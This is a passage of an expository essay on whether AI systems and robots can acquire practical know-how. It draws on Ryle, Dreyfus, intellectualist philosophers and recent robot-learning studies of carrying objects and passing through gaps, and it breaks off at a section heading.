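# Can AI systems acquire practical know-how about objects, obstacles and movement?

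## What is practical know-how, and what would show that a machine has it?

Practical know-how is the knowledge people show when they do something well, such as balancing on a bicycle, gripping an egg without breaking it or steering a trolley past a table leg. They usually gain it by practice and often cannot put it into words. Philosophers contrast it with propositional knowledge, the knowledge that something is the case, which can be stated in a sentence. The contrast matters for AI because the best-known systems learned mostly from sentences, while engineers are also building systems that learn by moving robot arms, hands and legs. Deciding whether any of them can acquire know-how about objects, obstacles and movement requires both experiments and an account of what counts as having it.

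### Carrying a full mug

Suppose someone carries a full mug of coffee out of a kitchen, around a chair and through a half-open door. Some of the knowledge relevant to this task is physics that anyone can state. Coffee in a cup sloshes back and forth at a natural frequency, much as a pendulum swings at its own rate. The fluid dynamicist Rouslan Krechetnikov and a graduate student used a high-speed camera to film people carrying cups. Scientific American's *Physicists Dive into Oscillation Frequency of Coffee* reports their finding that walking rocks the cup in large, regular swings. When the rhythm of those swings comes near the coffee's natural frequency, each swing adds to the last and a spill becomes more likely. Smaller jolts from uneven strides and floors make the sloshing worse. Live Science's *Science Reveals How Not to Spill Your Coffee When Walking* gives the resulting advice as two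 rules, to walk slowly and to watch the cup instead of your feet.

A person could memorize all of this and still spill the drink. Each footfall sends a force up through the body to the hand while the mug's inertia pulls it down, so the fingers have to tighten at the right moment. *Sophisticated use of upper limb haptic interactions during adaptive locomotion* (MacLellan, Ivanenko and colleagues, 2025) reviews an experiment in which grip force peaked less than 30 milliseconds after the load did. That is too soon for a reaction, so the nervous system must have predicted the load. The arm muscles that cushion the object also start working before the heel lands.

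The hand moves the coffee only through the cup. *Preparing to move*, a study of how people handle such objects, notes that the liquid then pushes back on the hand and can knock it off course, so the carrier has to keep making subtle adjustments. The right adjustments depend on the shape of the cup and how much coffee is left in it, as *Dynamical stability and mechanical impedance are optimized* points out, so taking a sip on the way changes the task slightly.

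A walker also has to get through the gap between the chair and the wall. According to *Visuomotor Control of Human Adaptive Locomotion*, people generally turn their shoulders when an opening is narrower than about 1.1 to 1.3 times their shoulder width. They begin the turn around two steps before the opening, and in safe conditions they turn just far enough to leave a small margin. They also have to allow for whatever they are holding, though hardly anyone carrying a tray through a doorway could name the ratio they are using. Higuchi, Seya and Imanaka (2012) studied this adjustment in *Rule for Scaling Shoulder Rotation Angles while Walking through Apertures* by having eight people walk through narrow gaps while holding horizontal bars, the longest of them 2.5 times as wide as the walker's body.

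### Knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave this difference its usual name, "knowing how" and "knowing that". Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can. The opponent can recite them all but still plays badly. Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, observed that a boy can also learn chess by watching which moves other people allow, and play correctly without being able to state a single rule. Ryle concluded that know-how is a disposition, a readiness to act well across many different situations. He also argued that if every intelligent act required consulting a rule first, no intelligent act could ever begin.

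Some philosophers, called intellectualists, hold that know-how is a kind of propositional knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes a standard case against them, in which an instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a learner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The learner now knows a true proposition about how to swim but may still be unable to swim. Intellectualists often reply that the learner has the right proposition but does not yet grasp it in a practical way. Their critics object that nobody has clearly explained what grasping a proposition in a practical way is.

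Tacit knowledge, a term associated with the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, is knowledge that people use but cannot state. ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don't Know Know-How* gives the example of Destin Sandlin, an expert cyclist. Welders built him a bicycle whose front wheel turned the opposite way from the handlebars. He understood the mechanism completely but could not ride the bicycle until he had practiced daily for eight months. By then he could no longer ride an ordinary bicycle, though he regained that skill in 15 minutes.

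Researchers can sometimes work out what people know tacitly from how they move. In *Simplified internal models in human control of complex objects*, participants used a robotic device to push a simulated cup with a ball rolling inside it, which stood in for a cup of sloshing coffee. They had to bring both the cup and the ball to rest at a target. When and how hard people push depends on what they expect the ball to do, so the experimenters could compare the pushes with five candidate models of the cup and ball without asking people to explain their technique.

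An affordance is a possibility for action that an object offers a given body. The idea comes from the psychologist James Gibson, and *Information Is Where You Find It* illustrates it with a gap, which is passable only if it is wider than the animal. A half-open door affords passage to a person who turns sideways but not to a robot on a broad wheeled base, so measuring the door alone is not enough to tell whether it affords passage.

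The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, while a one-year-old's perception and mobility were difficult or impossible to give them. This became known as Moravec's paradox, and people often repeat it as a law that what is hard for humans is easy for AI, and vice versa. Arvind Narayanan disputes the law in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He argues that nobody has tested it, and that it looks true because researchers pay little attention to the many tasks that are easy for both humans and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, defends the weaker claim that a task's difficulty for people is at best a weak guide to its difficulty for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit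 numbers in the 1950s but didn't match people at marking out the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. Narayanan's objection doesn't refute this weaker claim, which is enough to rule out guessing a robot's abilities from human ones.

### Three kinds of system

A language model is a network that learns mainly by predicting text. Its training data describes mugs only in words, although in a very large number of them. A multimodal model also takes in images or video, so its training data may show mugs tilting, slipping and spilling, but the model has never pushed one. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), notes that an image can show an object's shape but leave its weight and friction uncertain. A small push can reveal how the object responds to force.

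The remaining kind of system controls a body. It receives camera images, joint angles and sometimes signals from touch sensors, and it outputs movements. Those movements change the scene and therefore what the system senses next. Gao and colleagues call this a closed loop and stress that finishing a task depends on physical effects, which are not guaranteed by a plausible description or sequence of actions. A machine can be of more than one kind. For example, a vision-language-action model, or VLA, starts as a model of images and text, and engineers then train it further on robot data until it outputs movements.

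A policy is the rule or network that turns what a robot senses into its next action. Engineers build policies in a few ways, often in combination. Pretraining is general learning from a large store of text, images or robot recordings, before any training for a particular job. For example, it can teach a network much about mugs, including what they look like and what people do with them. In imitation learning, the network learns to copy demonstrations. Typically, a person drives the robot through the task by remote control (teleoperation), and the recording pairs what the robot sensed at each moment with what the person made it do. Training then adjusts the network until its outputs resemble the person's commands.

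Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The policy tries actions, a formula written by the designers gives each result a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Much of this happens in simulation, because real failures take time and can break things. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 learning methods for robot hands, 54 of which use reinforcement learning in a simulator. In about half of those 54, a "teacher" policy first learns with information that no real robot can sense, such as the exact friction of an object, and a "student" policy then learns to reproduce the teacher's behavior from camera images and joint readings. Learning from human demonstrations has since overtaken simulation in this field, accounting for 22 of the 34 papers from 2025.

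In *SteadyTray*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot on a task similar to the mug task, walking while carrying loose objects on a tray. They first trained a policy to walk at a commanded speed with the tray level. They then froze that policy and trained a second network to correct it, with extra reward for keeping the object upright and in contact with the tray. In 20-second simulated trials, the walking policy alone kept the object from tipping or falling in 47.4% of trials, and the best corrected version did so in 96.9%.

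### A working test

Philosophers who disagree about what know-how is can still agree about what would be evidence of it. This section proposes a test for machines with four criteria: the system succeeds under varied conditions, corrects its actions while performing them, recovers from errors, and recognizes what it cannot do. Intellectualists and followers of Ryle can both use this test. So can skeptics such as Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that skilled action needs a body, because passing the test would leave open whether the machine's know-how is of the human kind.

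Testing under varied conditions separates skill from luck. Ryle described a soldier who hits the bull's-eye once. If the soldier has the skill, the next shots will land on or near the target even when the wind strengthens, the range changes or the target moves. For the mug, similar tests would use a taller cup, a slippery floor or a chair that someone has shifted. Robots can be surprisingly sensitive to changes in their surroundings. *Mulligan* (2026), a paper on collecting training data for robots, cites a policy that went from 13 successes in 20 attempts to none in 8 after an unrelated change to the laboratory, although the starting conditions for the task were identical.

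Correction during the action is closest to what Ryle meant when he wrote that a skillful person is "ready to detect and correct lapses". For example, someone carrying a mug of coffee slows down when the coffee starts to climb one side. A robot that replayed a fixed recording of human movements might cross an empty room without a spill, but it would fail this part of the test at the first bump. Experimenters can measure correction by pushing the robot or the object it carries. When Huang and colleagues applied random forces to their simulated robot, the corrected policy kept the object upright in 84.6% of trials, compared with 9.1% for the walking policy alone. When they applied the forces to the object instead, the figures were 74.6% and 25.2%.

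Gao and colleagues illustrate recovery with a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot may have relied on an outdated estimate of the cup's position, used a poor grasp, or moved too late. If it continues with its plan, it will try to wash a cup it isn't holding. To recover, it has to notice that the cup is missing and find a way back from a situation its plan did not include.

People routinely recognize their limits without remarking on it, as when they turn their shoulders before a doorway, put down a mug to open a stiff door, or make two trips. A robot can do the equivalent by stopping, asking for help or choosing another route. Recognizing limits is the most debatable of the four marks, because many skilled people overestimate themselves. It belongs on the list because a robot that misjudges what it can carry may scald somebody. It counts only if the robot also succeeds at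 tasks, since a machine that refused every job would never exceed its limits.

All four marks come in degrees. A person can partly know how to do something, as Ryle observed, so the useful results are success rates under stated conditions.

### Why a description or a single video is not enough

A correct description of how to carry a mug meets none of the four marks, because nothing has moved yet and there has been no disturbance to correct or slip to recover from. The mark about limits comes closest to being an exception, because a language model can correctly write that a certain robot is too wide for a certain door. This is useful propositional knowledge, but it becomes evidence that the robot recognizes its limits only if the robot stops at the door. Ryle accepted that a surgeon must know many medical truths, but he located the surgeon's skill in hands that make the correct movements.

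A demonstration video at least shows that a body has moved. *Hold My Beer* (2025) presents a humanoid that walks with an almost full cup of water and keeps its hand steady when someone shoves it. Such a clip can show one real correction, but not how often the robot spills or what it does with a different cup. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, adds that a clip can also mislead, since it may show the one success in 100 attempts, use a scene that avoids whatever the robot is bad at, or hide slowness and mistakes through editing.

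Even an honest, unedited success proves little about how reliable a robot is. If a robot fails with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with *n* straight successes. That rate is 95% after one success and about 26% after ten in a row, and it takes 59 to bring it below 5%. These figures apply only to the conditions tested, so a run of successes with one mug on one floor doesn't show how often the robot would fail with other mugs or on other floors.

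Published research often leaves out the information needed for this calculation. Of the 113 papers in Abuelsamen's survey, only 70 give the number of trials behind a reported success rate. Papers also define success differently. One paper on grasping requires the robot to hold the object 10 centimeters above the table for 20 seconds, while another accepts half a second in simulation. In *SteadyTray*, Huang and colleagues give percentages for the simulated robot. For the physical robot, where such figures matter most, they describe runs in which it carried a coffee cup and a water-filled wine glass, but they don't say how many attempts it made or how many failed.

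## Why did Dreyfus think skilled action needs a body?

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s onward that AI researchers had misunderstood everyday skill. While he was teaching at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), students told him that its AI laboratory was making his courses on knowledge and perception obsolete. According to *Hubert Dreyfus* (Brey, 2001), the RAND Corporation, a research organization, then recruited him to evaluate the work of the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. In 1964 he reported that they were on the wrong track, and RAND released the report the next year over their objections.

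Dreyfus was criticizing symbolic AI, in which a program stores information as symbols and manipulates them by formal rules. Brey finds three assumptions behind this approach. The first is that human thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules, and the second is that the world consists of separate, independent elements. The third, which matters most for know-how, is that everything people understand could be written down as rules that apply in any context. If that were true, a programmer could give a machine a cyclist's skill even if cyclists follow no rules.

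Dreyfus's alternative came from phenomenology, a branch of philosophy that describes how things appear in first-person experience, and especially from the work of Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, used their ideas in an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. To act well, an agent must respond to what is relevant in its situation and ignore the rest, and what is relevant keeps changing.
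2. A program that relies on stored facts needs a way to select the relevant ones. If it selects them by using descriptions of typical situations, it needs a way to select the right description, and so on without end.
3. People avoid this regress through skilled coping, which is fluent action that responds to a situation without deliberation. With experience, situations come to draw the right responses from them directly.
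4. Which responses a situation draws depends on the person's needs, body, ways of moving and culture.
5. A program that could learn to act intelligently in the human world would therefore need a model of a body and motivations very much like ours.

### The problem of relevance

Marvin Minsky, who headed MIT's AI laboratory, believed that a few million facts about objects and their functions would give a computer common sense. Dreyfus thought the real difficulty was knowing which facts mattered in a given situation. One version of this difficulty is the frame problem, which is how a program that keeps a description of the world can work out which parts are out of date after something changes. Suppose a robot carrying a mug pushes a chair aside. The cushion on the chair moves too, but the door stays where it was and the coffee stays hot. A person doesn't check these things one by one, but a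 program needs some way to decide which checks it can skip.

Minsky proposed organizing facts into data structures called frames. Each frame describes a typical situation, such as a child's birthday party, and supplies default values for whatever the program has not observed. Dreyfus objected that a system of frames "isn't in a situation". To use the birthday frame, the program must first recognize that it is at a birthday party, which requires picking out the relevant facts about the room. To do that, it would need another frame, which it would also have to choose.

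No list of relevant features made in advance seems long enough either. In Dreyfus's example, someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its jockey and its past performance. Occasionally the result depends on the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's quarrel with the owner, and experienced bettors who come across such a fact can see that it matters. Programmers in the 1960s and early 1970s avoided the problem by working in "micro-worlds", artificial settings where they had fixed the possibly relevant features beforehand. They hoped to extend their programs to everyday life, but Dreyfus reports that they did not succeed.

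The regress is a serious problem for a program that can recognize a situation only by looking up another description. It stops if some process recognizes situations without looking anything up. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, suggested that human common sense works this way. They wrote that a child who plays with liquids and solids every day for several years may learn to recognize typical cases and respond to them without forming a theory of physics.

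### How a situation draws a response

Heidegger distinguished two ways people encounter things. A hammer is present-at-hand when someone contemplates it as an object with a certain weight and shape. It is ready-to-hand when a carpenter is absorbed in using it and attends to the work rather than the hammer. In Dreyfus's example of leaving a room, people who are coping well head out through the door without experiencing it as a door, or as anything else.

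Dreyfus uses the term "solicitation" for the pull that skilled people respond to. A solicitation differs from a mere affordance. A doorway affords passage to anyone who fits through it, but it draws only someone who has a reason to leave.

Merleau-Ponty thought that people and higher animals respond to such pulls by constantly moving toward a "maximal grip" on their situation. In a gallery, people step backward or forward until they can take in both the whole picture and its details. *Intelligence without representation* (Dreyfus, 2002) applies the idea to tennis. An expert who is playing well feels the arm rise and the racket turn to suit the ball, the court and the running opponent. The player senses whether the swing is getting closer to the right one but could not say in advance what angle the racket should reach. Dreyfus borrows Merleau-Ponty's comparison with a soap bubble, which becomes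 a sphere because each bit of soap responds to local forces, although nothing in it represents a sphere.

What people learn in this way changes how things look to them, which in turn guides what they do next. Merleau-Ponty called this feedback loop the intentional arc. Dreyfus illustrates it with a teacher who has learned to ignore the chalk dust in the corners of the classroom and the marks on the desks but attends to the marks on the blackboard. When the room gets too warm, the teacher feels drawn to open the windows. The teacher also takes for granted that writing on the blackboard doesn't affect the windows, even if the words are "open windows". A program with a stored description of the room would have to establish that somehow. The teacher never has to consider it, because experience has already shaped which changes stand out and what else the teacher expects might change with them.

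### From following rules to expertise

Even if skill is not a matter of rules, many lessons begin with them. Dreyfus explains this with five stages that adults pass through when they learn from an instructor. Novice drivers follow rules about features that anyone can identify without experience. For example, they shift to second gear when the speedometer reads ten miles an hour. Advanced beginners have met enough real cases to recognize features that nobody can define exactly, such as the sound of an engine straining, and they follow rules that refer to these too.

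As drivers gain experience, the number of things to notice becomes overwhelming. Competent drivers cope by choosing a plan, which determines what they attend to and what they ignore. On a curved exit ramp, a competent driver considers the speed, the road surface and the time pressure, decides the car is going too fast, and decides whether to brake. Drivers at this stage feel responsible for the result, and Dreyfus thought they needed this emotional involvement to improve further, because good and bad experiences strengthen some responses and inhibit others.

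A proficient driver approaching a wet curve sees immediately that the car is going too fast but still has to decide what to do. An expert slows down in the right way without deciding. The expert has learned to tell apart situations that look alike to the proficient driver, and to respond to each differently. Dreyfus cites an estimate that a chess master can distinguish about 50,000 types of position.

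Dreyfus gives two pieces of evidence for this account in *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment*. The Dreyfus brothers had Julio Kaplan, a former international junior chess champion, play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers presented at about one per second. Kaplan more than held his own in a series of games against a slightly weaker master. Dreyfus also describes Air Force instructor pilots who taught beginners a fixed order for scanning the instruments and believed they followed it themselves. When psychologists tracked the instructors' eyes during simulated flights, the eye movements varied with the situation and seemed to follow no rule.

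Kaplan was only one player, and adding numbers may have left him some room to think. The pilots show that experts can be wrong about how they do something, which is a good reason not to build a machine from experts' explanations. But the pilots' brains may still have been following a more complicated rule that neither the pilots nor the psychologists had identified.

### Do experts act without thinking?

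Dreyfus relied heavily on what skilled action feels like, which other philosophers dispute. He held that people hammer worse when they watch themselves do it, at least in the short run. Montero (2016) questions the widespread belief that thinking about a golf putt or a piano arpeggio spoils it, and develops a theory of expertise in which the conscious mind has an important role. *Chess and the conscious mind* (Montero, 2018) argues that chess players deliberate consciously even when each has only one minute for the whole game. Its evidence comes from two small studies and from players' reports of their own experience.

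Dreyfus's position already allowed for some kinds of thought in expert action. *Mind over Machine*, which he wrote with his brother Stuart, describes such action as "arational". Gobet (2018), in *Reply to Dreyfus & Rousse (2018)*, quotes their definition of the term as action "without conscious analytic decomposition and recombination". Dreyfus accepted that chess experts analyze and deliberate, but he held that they deliberate about a position they have already grasped intuitively. He also allowed for conscious self-monitoring when people are learning a skill or using it in difficult or unfamiliar conditions, as Gehrman and Schwenkler point out in *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence*. Stuart Dreyfus had also argued in 1982 that chess is a special case. Players can look ahead because an imagined position is as complete and meaningful to them as the one on the board, and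 this is true of few other activities.

Researchers who have reviewed the dispute tend to take a middle position. *Concepts without intuition lose the game* finds both sides too extreme and concludes that chess expertise combines intuition with deliberate search. Ivy (2023), in *Getting Sophisticated*, draws on recent cognitive science to argue for similar hybrid accounts of skill in general. This counts against Dreyfus's picture of the expert who responds without deliberating, but less against his argument about relevance, because a player with two seconds to deliberate still has to consider the right few moves.

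John McDowell's objection concerns perception. In *Mind and World* (1994), which Gehrman and Schwenkler discuss, he held that experience already involves the same conceptual capacities people use when they reflect on their reasons. On this view, someone who turns sideways at a narrow doorway sees that the gap is narrow and could give that as a reason for turning.

In *Overcoming the myth of the mental*, Dreyfus (2006) returned to a criticism of McDowell that he had made in an address the year before. In that address, as Gehrman and Schwenkler summarize it, he argued that skilled people respond directly to what is relevant, without mentally representing it or the goal that makes it relevant. According to *Hubert Dreyfus on Perceptual Expertise*, a critique of his view, he also thought that representing the world as a set of facts opens a gap between mind and world. Bergamin (2016), in *In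 the Beginning was the Word*, defends the view that practical experience has to go through a kind of translation before it becomes conceptual. A walker's reason for turning would then be a translation of something that was not yet conceptual when the body turned.

Introspection is a poor way to decide between Dreyfus and McDowell. Gehrman and Schwenkler quote the philosopher Sean Kelly, who compares people who find explicit intentions in every action to a child who thinks the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever the child looks. Dreyfus has a similar problem, since he cannot examine his own unreflective action without reflecting on it. In any case, McDowell places concepts within experience, so his view gives no reason to think that a description of a doorway could replace walking through one.

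### Brooks, Agre, Wheeler and Freeman

By the late 1980s, some AI researchers had accepted parts of Dreyfus's critique. Rodney Brooks at MIT designed mobile robots that continually checked their sensors instead of consulting an internal model of the world, so they had no model to go out of date when something moved. Dreyfus called this an important advance. But the robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings, much as ants do, and they did not learn. Brooks had in effect decided in advance what could be relevant to them. He later joined the philosopher Daniel Dennett in a project to build Cog, a humanoid robot that was supposed to speak and handle objects. By Dreyfus's account, the project met none of its goals, although Dennett told him it had made progress on all of them and blamed the shortfall on a lack of graduate students.

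Phil Agre and David Chapman wrote Pengi, a program that played a computer game in which the player and penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. Pengi represented a block by its current role in the game, such as the block to kick, and treated any block in that role the same way. Dreyfus admitted that Agre had understood one of Heidegger's points better than he had, which was that "ready-to-hand" describes what something is for and not a special class of tools. But Pengi responded to each role by a fixed rule and learned nothing from the result.

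The philosopher Michael Wheeler proposed "action-oriented representations", which contain little information, serve a particular action and describe things from the agent's own position. Such a representation might record that a cup is within reach on the left instead of giving its coordinates in the room. Dreyfus objected that the agent would still have to retrieve the right representations and revise them as things changed, which is the frame problem again. He also claimed that coping at its most basic involves no representations. His argument doesn't depend on this stronger claim, because a learned process that automatically brought up the right representation would also stop the regress.

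Dreyfus saw more promise in a brain model by the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who had studied how rabbits learn smells. In Freeman's account, a hungry rabbit sniffs around until it finds food, and the connections between its neurons then strengthen according to how well the result satisfied its need. When the rabbit later meets a similar smell, activity spreads across its entire olfactory bulb, a part of the brain that processes smells. The activity settles toward one of several stable patterns, called attractors, as a ball rolls toward the bottom of a bowl. Which pattern it approaches depends on what such smells have meant to the rabbit before. Freeman also reported that learning a new smell shifts all the existing patterns. Dreyfus saw this process as a physical basis for the intentional arc, since past experience shapes the response without the brain looking up a stored fact.

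Dreyfus also used the model to explain how a tennis player's body could approach an optimum, or maximal grip, that the brain does not represent. This is puzzling because in the children's game of "hot and cold", whoever gives the clues has to know where the hidden object is. Dreyfus answered that Freeman's landscape of attractors supplies a direction at every point, as a slope does for a river, without anything marking the lowest point in advance. Freeman had programmed his model, but he did not claim to know in detail how learning produces an attractor, and Dreyfus wrote that time would tell whether the model was on the right track.

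After recognizing a carrot as something to eat, a rabbit still has to move to reach it. In note 11 of the 2007 paper, Dreyfus says that this requires "an actor-critic version of temporal difference reinforcement learning". In this method, an actor chooses movements while a critic predicts how much reward is still to come. The method adjusts both according to how much better or worse things turn out than the critic predicted. The rabbit would learn its movements and expectations slowly, over many attempts. If the expected reward then dropped suddenly because the carrot was out of reach, the rabbit's brain would switch to another learned action, such as dragging the carrot. Dreyfus therefore explained how fluent movement is learned by using a method that engineers already had, and robots have since learned to walk by related methods.

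### A body very much like ours

Dreyfus thought that even with a good model of the brain, a program would also need "a model of a body very much like ours", because what people find significant depends on their needs, their size, how they move and how their culture has taught them to see themselves. The model would have to include human needs, desires, pleasures, pains, ways of moving and cultural background. Otherwise, he wrote, the project "can't get off the ground". He thought computers with such detailed models of human bodies and brains had no chance of becoming real.

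Dreyfus's example of a chair shows why skilled action has so many requirements. He argued that people feel drawn to sit in chairs partly because human bodies get tired and, unlike those of flamingos, bend at the knees in a suitable way. People also have to learn how to sit, and they have to grow up in a culture that uses chairs. People in traditional Japan would not have felt drawn to a chair in the same way.

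Dreyfus applied this condition to acting intelligently in the human world, not to every skill. He accepted that a being with no body could master chess on an imagined board, needing only to perceive or imagine a position and change it by acting. A robot arm with a camera meets that much weaker requirement, and so does a simulated one. The humanoid that learned to carry a tray in simulation also fits his account, because its designers had decided that keeping the object upright mattered and had written this into the reward. If he is right, such a robot will have trouble in cases its designers have not settled, such as when a child runs into its path and the coffee suddenly matters much less.

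### What counts as similar?

Neural networks were harder for Dreyfus to criticize, since nobody writes rules for them. Training adjusts the strengths of a network's connections until similar inputs produce similar outputs. The network doesn't have to retrieve a memory or select a frame. Dreyfus welcomed this as a model of how past experience could guide skilled action.

In their 1988 paper, however, Dreyfus and Dreyfus had raised an objection that doesn't depend on rules. A useful network has to generalize by giving new inputs the same response as earlier inputs of the same type, and they asked what counts as the same type. Suppose a network is trained to pick up mugs on a hundred examples, all with the handle on the right. When it is given a mug with the handle on the left, it reaches to the right. Its designers would say it had failed to learn "grasp the handle", but it may have learned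 "grasp the right-hand side", which fits all hundred examples equally well.

Designers can prevent this by restricting what the network can learn. The brothers replied that such a network would show only the intelligence its designers had built in for that context, and would lack the common sense to adapt to others. They concluded that a network could learn humanlike associations from its own experience only if it shared people's needs, desires and emotions and had a humanlike body, with its "vulnerability to injury".

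Dreyfus later described three ways a human body and brain help people generalize alike. The brain's structure rules out some generalizations from the start. The body affects which examples people meet early and often, beginning with things they can reach. It also affects what counts as success, because some outcomes satisfy a person and others don't. In reinforcement learning, a researcher defines success instead. A network with no front or back, no preferred way of moving and no emotional response to failure would have little chance of noticing the similarities people notice.

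Dreyfus's argument shows that something has to limit how a learner generalizes from examples, but not that only a body can do this. Engineers can take examples from human demonstrations, choose their order and design rewards around what people want. The sociologist Harry Collins has also argued that people can learn much of a practice by talking with those who do it.

### What still applies to learned systems

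Some of Dreyfus's claims therefore apply only to symbolic AI. The regress of frames is a problem for programs that depend on stored descriptions, and his point that experts do not follow explicit rules is not an objection to a network that has no such rules. Learned systems still face the problem of similarity and the difficulty of noticing that something outside the current task has become relevant. Experimenters can test for both problems by changing the objects or surroundings after training.

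Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, restates the critique for modern deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Shakeri grants that these networks can pick out what is relevant without a regress. They do it through an operation called attention, in which the network gives each item *j* in its input, such as a word, a score *s*ᵢⱼ for its relevance to item *i*. It then turns the scores into weights:

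αᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢₖ)

The weights for each item *i* add up to 1, so giving more weight to one word leaves less for the others. The network learns to compute the scores during training, so no programmer has to specify which words matter.

Shakeri objects that such a network calculates relevance without caring about anything. Care, in Heidegger's sense, is the concern of a being that will die and whose choices therefore matter to it. Shakeri argues that a system without care cannot recognize when its objective is the wrong one. One example is a medical triage algorithm that reduces costs by denying treatment to expensive patients. Shakeri accepts the usual explanation of this failure, that someone specified the objective badly, but considers it incomplete.

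An example closer to practical know-how is that some image generators have produced pants with three legs. Shakeri cites research that attributes this to how the models assemble pictures from small local patches. Shakeri's own explanation is that the models don't understand pants as something a two-legged body wears, and that more data or larger models cannot, in principle, fix this. The research on patches supports a less sweeping conclusion, because a different design might reduce a flaw in how a model assembles pictures.

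Shakeri concedes that Dreyfus was partly wrong about the engineering, since he doubted that computers would beat chess champions. In restating the critique, Shakeri asks what a machine is doing when it performs a task rather than whether it can perform it. That protects the critique from further engineering successes, but it also leaves little for experiments to test. If a robot safely carried full mugs of coffee through thousands of unfamiliar kitchens, that would be strong evidence against the Dreyfus brothers' view of generalization, but Shakeri could still say that the robot did not care whether the coffee spilled.

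## Could know-how be learned from words?

Dreyfus thought know-how rests on a body's long experience of dealing with things, so a system that learns from text would seem able to acquire little of it. Intellectualists and the sociologist Harry Collins both give language a larger role. Intellectualists dispute his account of what know-how is, holding that a skilled person knows facts about ways of acting. Collins agrees that conversation can't teach anyone to ride a bicycle, but argues that it can teach someone to understand riding and judge it as well as riders do. The two views are independent, and they have different consequences for a model trained on text.

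### Ryle's regress

Ryle argued that intellectualism would make intelligent action impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who does something uses their knowledge of how to do it.
2. If intellectualism is true, using that knowledge means using knowledge of some proposition.
3. To use knowledge of a proposition, a person must first consider the proposition.
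4. Considering a proposition is also something people do. By step 1 it takes know-how, which means considering a further proposition, and so on without end.

Someone reaching for a mug would have to get through an endless series of thoughts before moving a finger.

Intellectualists reply that step 1 holds only for what people do on purpose. A clown uses know-how to tumble, unlike a clumsy person who trips. Intellectualists also reject step 3. A driver who brakes at a red light uses the knowledge that the light is red without deliberately considering that proposition. In an example from the philosopher Carl Ginet, people leaving a room open the door and so show that they know it opens with a turn of the knob and a push, without having to put anything into words.

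Ryle's defenders have tried to restart the regress without step 3. Some propose that a person who uses a fact must know how to use it. Stanley, an intellectualist, answers that using know-how would then take further know-how too, so the regress would also apply to Ryle's view. Others point to actions like remembering to check the blind spot when reversing a car, which is intelligent but not deliberate and involves using the right fact at the right moment. If doing so takes know-how, and know-how is knowledge of facts, the regress begins again. Intellectualists can reply that checking the blind spot is evidence that the driver knows how to reverse, just as a tree's rings are evidence of its age, and that no further knowledge has to guide the check.

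The regress does refute the idea that people consult a fact before every act. Dreyfus used a similar regress against programs that had to look up a description of each situation. Neither argument rules out knowledge that guides movement without being looked up first.

### From "knows where" to "knows how"

The philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson published the best-known argument for intellectualism in 2001, and it is based on grammar. *Knowing How and Being Able* (Barker, 2024) explains it with everyday sentences. If Kristen knows when the movie starts, she knows a proposition that answers the question "When does the movie start?", such as "It starts at six." "Tiffany knows how to pull an espresso" has the same structure, so it should mean that Tiffany knows an answer to "How could I pull an espresso?" She may be able to express her answer only by demonstrating and saying "This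 is a way I can do it." One answer is enough, just as someone with a single recipe can know how to make pasta.

By Stanley and Williamson's definition, a person knows how to do something if, for some way *w* of doing it, the person knows that *w* is a way he or she could do it and thinks of *w* under a "practical mode of presentation". A mode of presentation is how someone thinks of a thing. In their example, a man sees his own burning pants in a mirror but doesn't realize he is looking at himself. He believes "that man's pants are on fire" but not "my pants are on fire", although both thoughts are about the same pants. Similarly, the learner whose instructor points to a swimmer thinks of that way of swimming as something she has seen, while the swimmer thinks of it as something to do.

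The philosopher Carlotta Pavese makes this idea more precise by comparing practical modes of presentation to computer programs. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations that a particular system can carry out and specifies how to combine them. On this account, an agent represents a task practically when it represents the task through instructions it can execute. Instructions that are practical for one agent can therefore be useless to another. An adult might be able to follow "Lift the mug, keep it level and turn sideways at the door", but a robot that accepts only commands to individual motors could not.

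Critics object that the argument from grammar relies too much on English. French speakers say "Marie sait nager" (literally "Marie knows to swim"), with no word for "how". Russian has a verb for know-how that never introduces a question or a that-clause. Russian speakers can say without contradiction that John knows how to play the piano but does not know how to do it, using a different verb in each half. Pavese, in *Skill in Epistemology II*, replies that the first half is about how one plays the piano in general and the second is about how John himself could play it.

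Pavese considers the dispute over grammar unsettled and thinks intentional action provides a better argument. Suppose Susie tries to annoy Joe by smoking. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but he hates the way she unconsciously taps the cigarette pack. Susie annoys Joe every time, yet she doesn't seem to know how to annoy him, because she is wrong about what bothers him. So know-how seems to require a correct belief about the means as well as a reliable result.

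Skilled ball players are a difficult case for this argument. They believe they watch the ball continuously, but their eyes jump ahead of it, so they catch well despite a false belief about how they do it. Intellectualists answer that the players also have a true belief, that *this* way of following the ball works. That may be so, but a belief that people can neither state nor recognize as theirs is very different from anything they could have read.

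### The ski instructor who can't do the stunt

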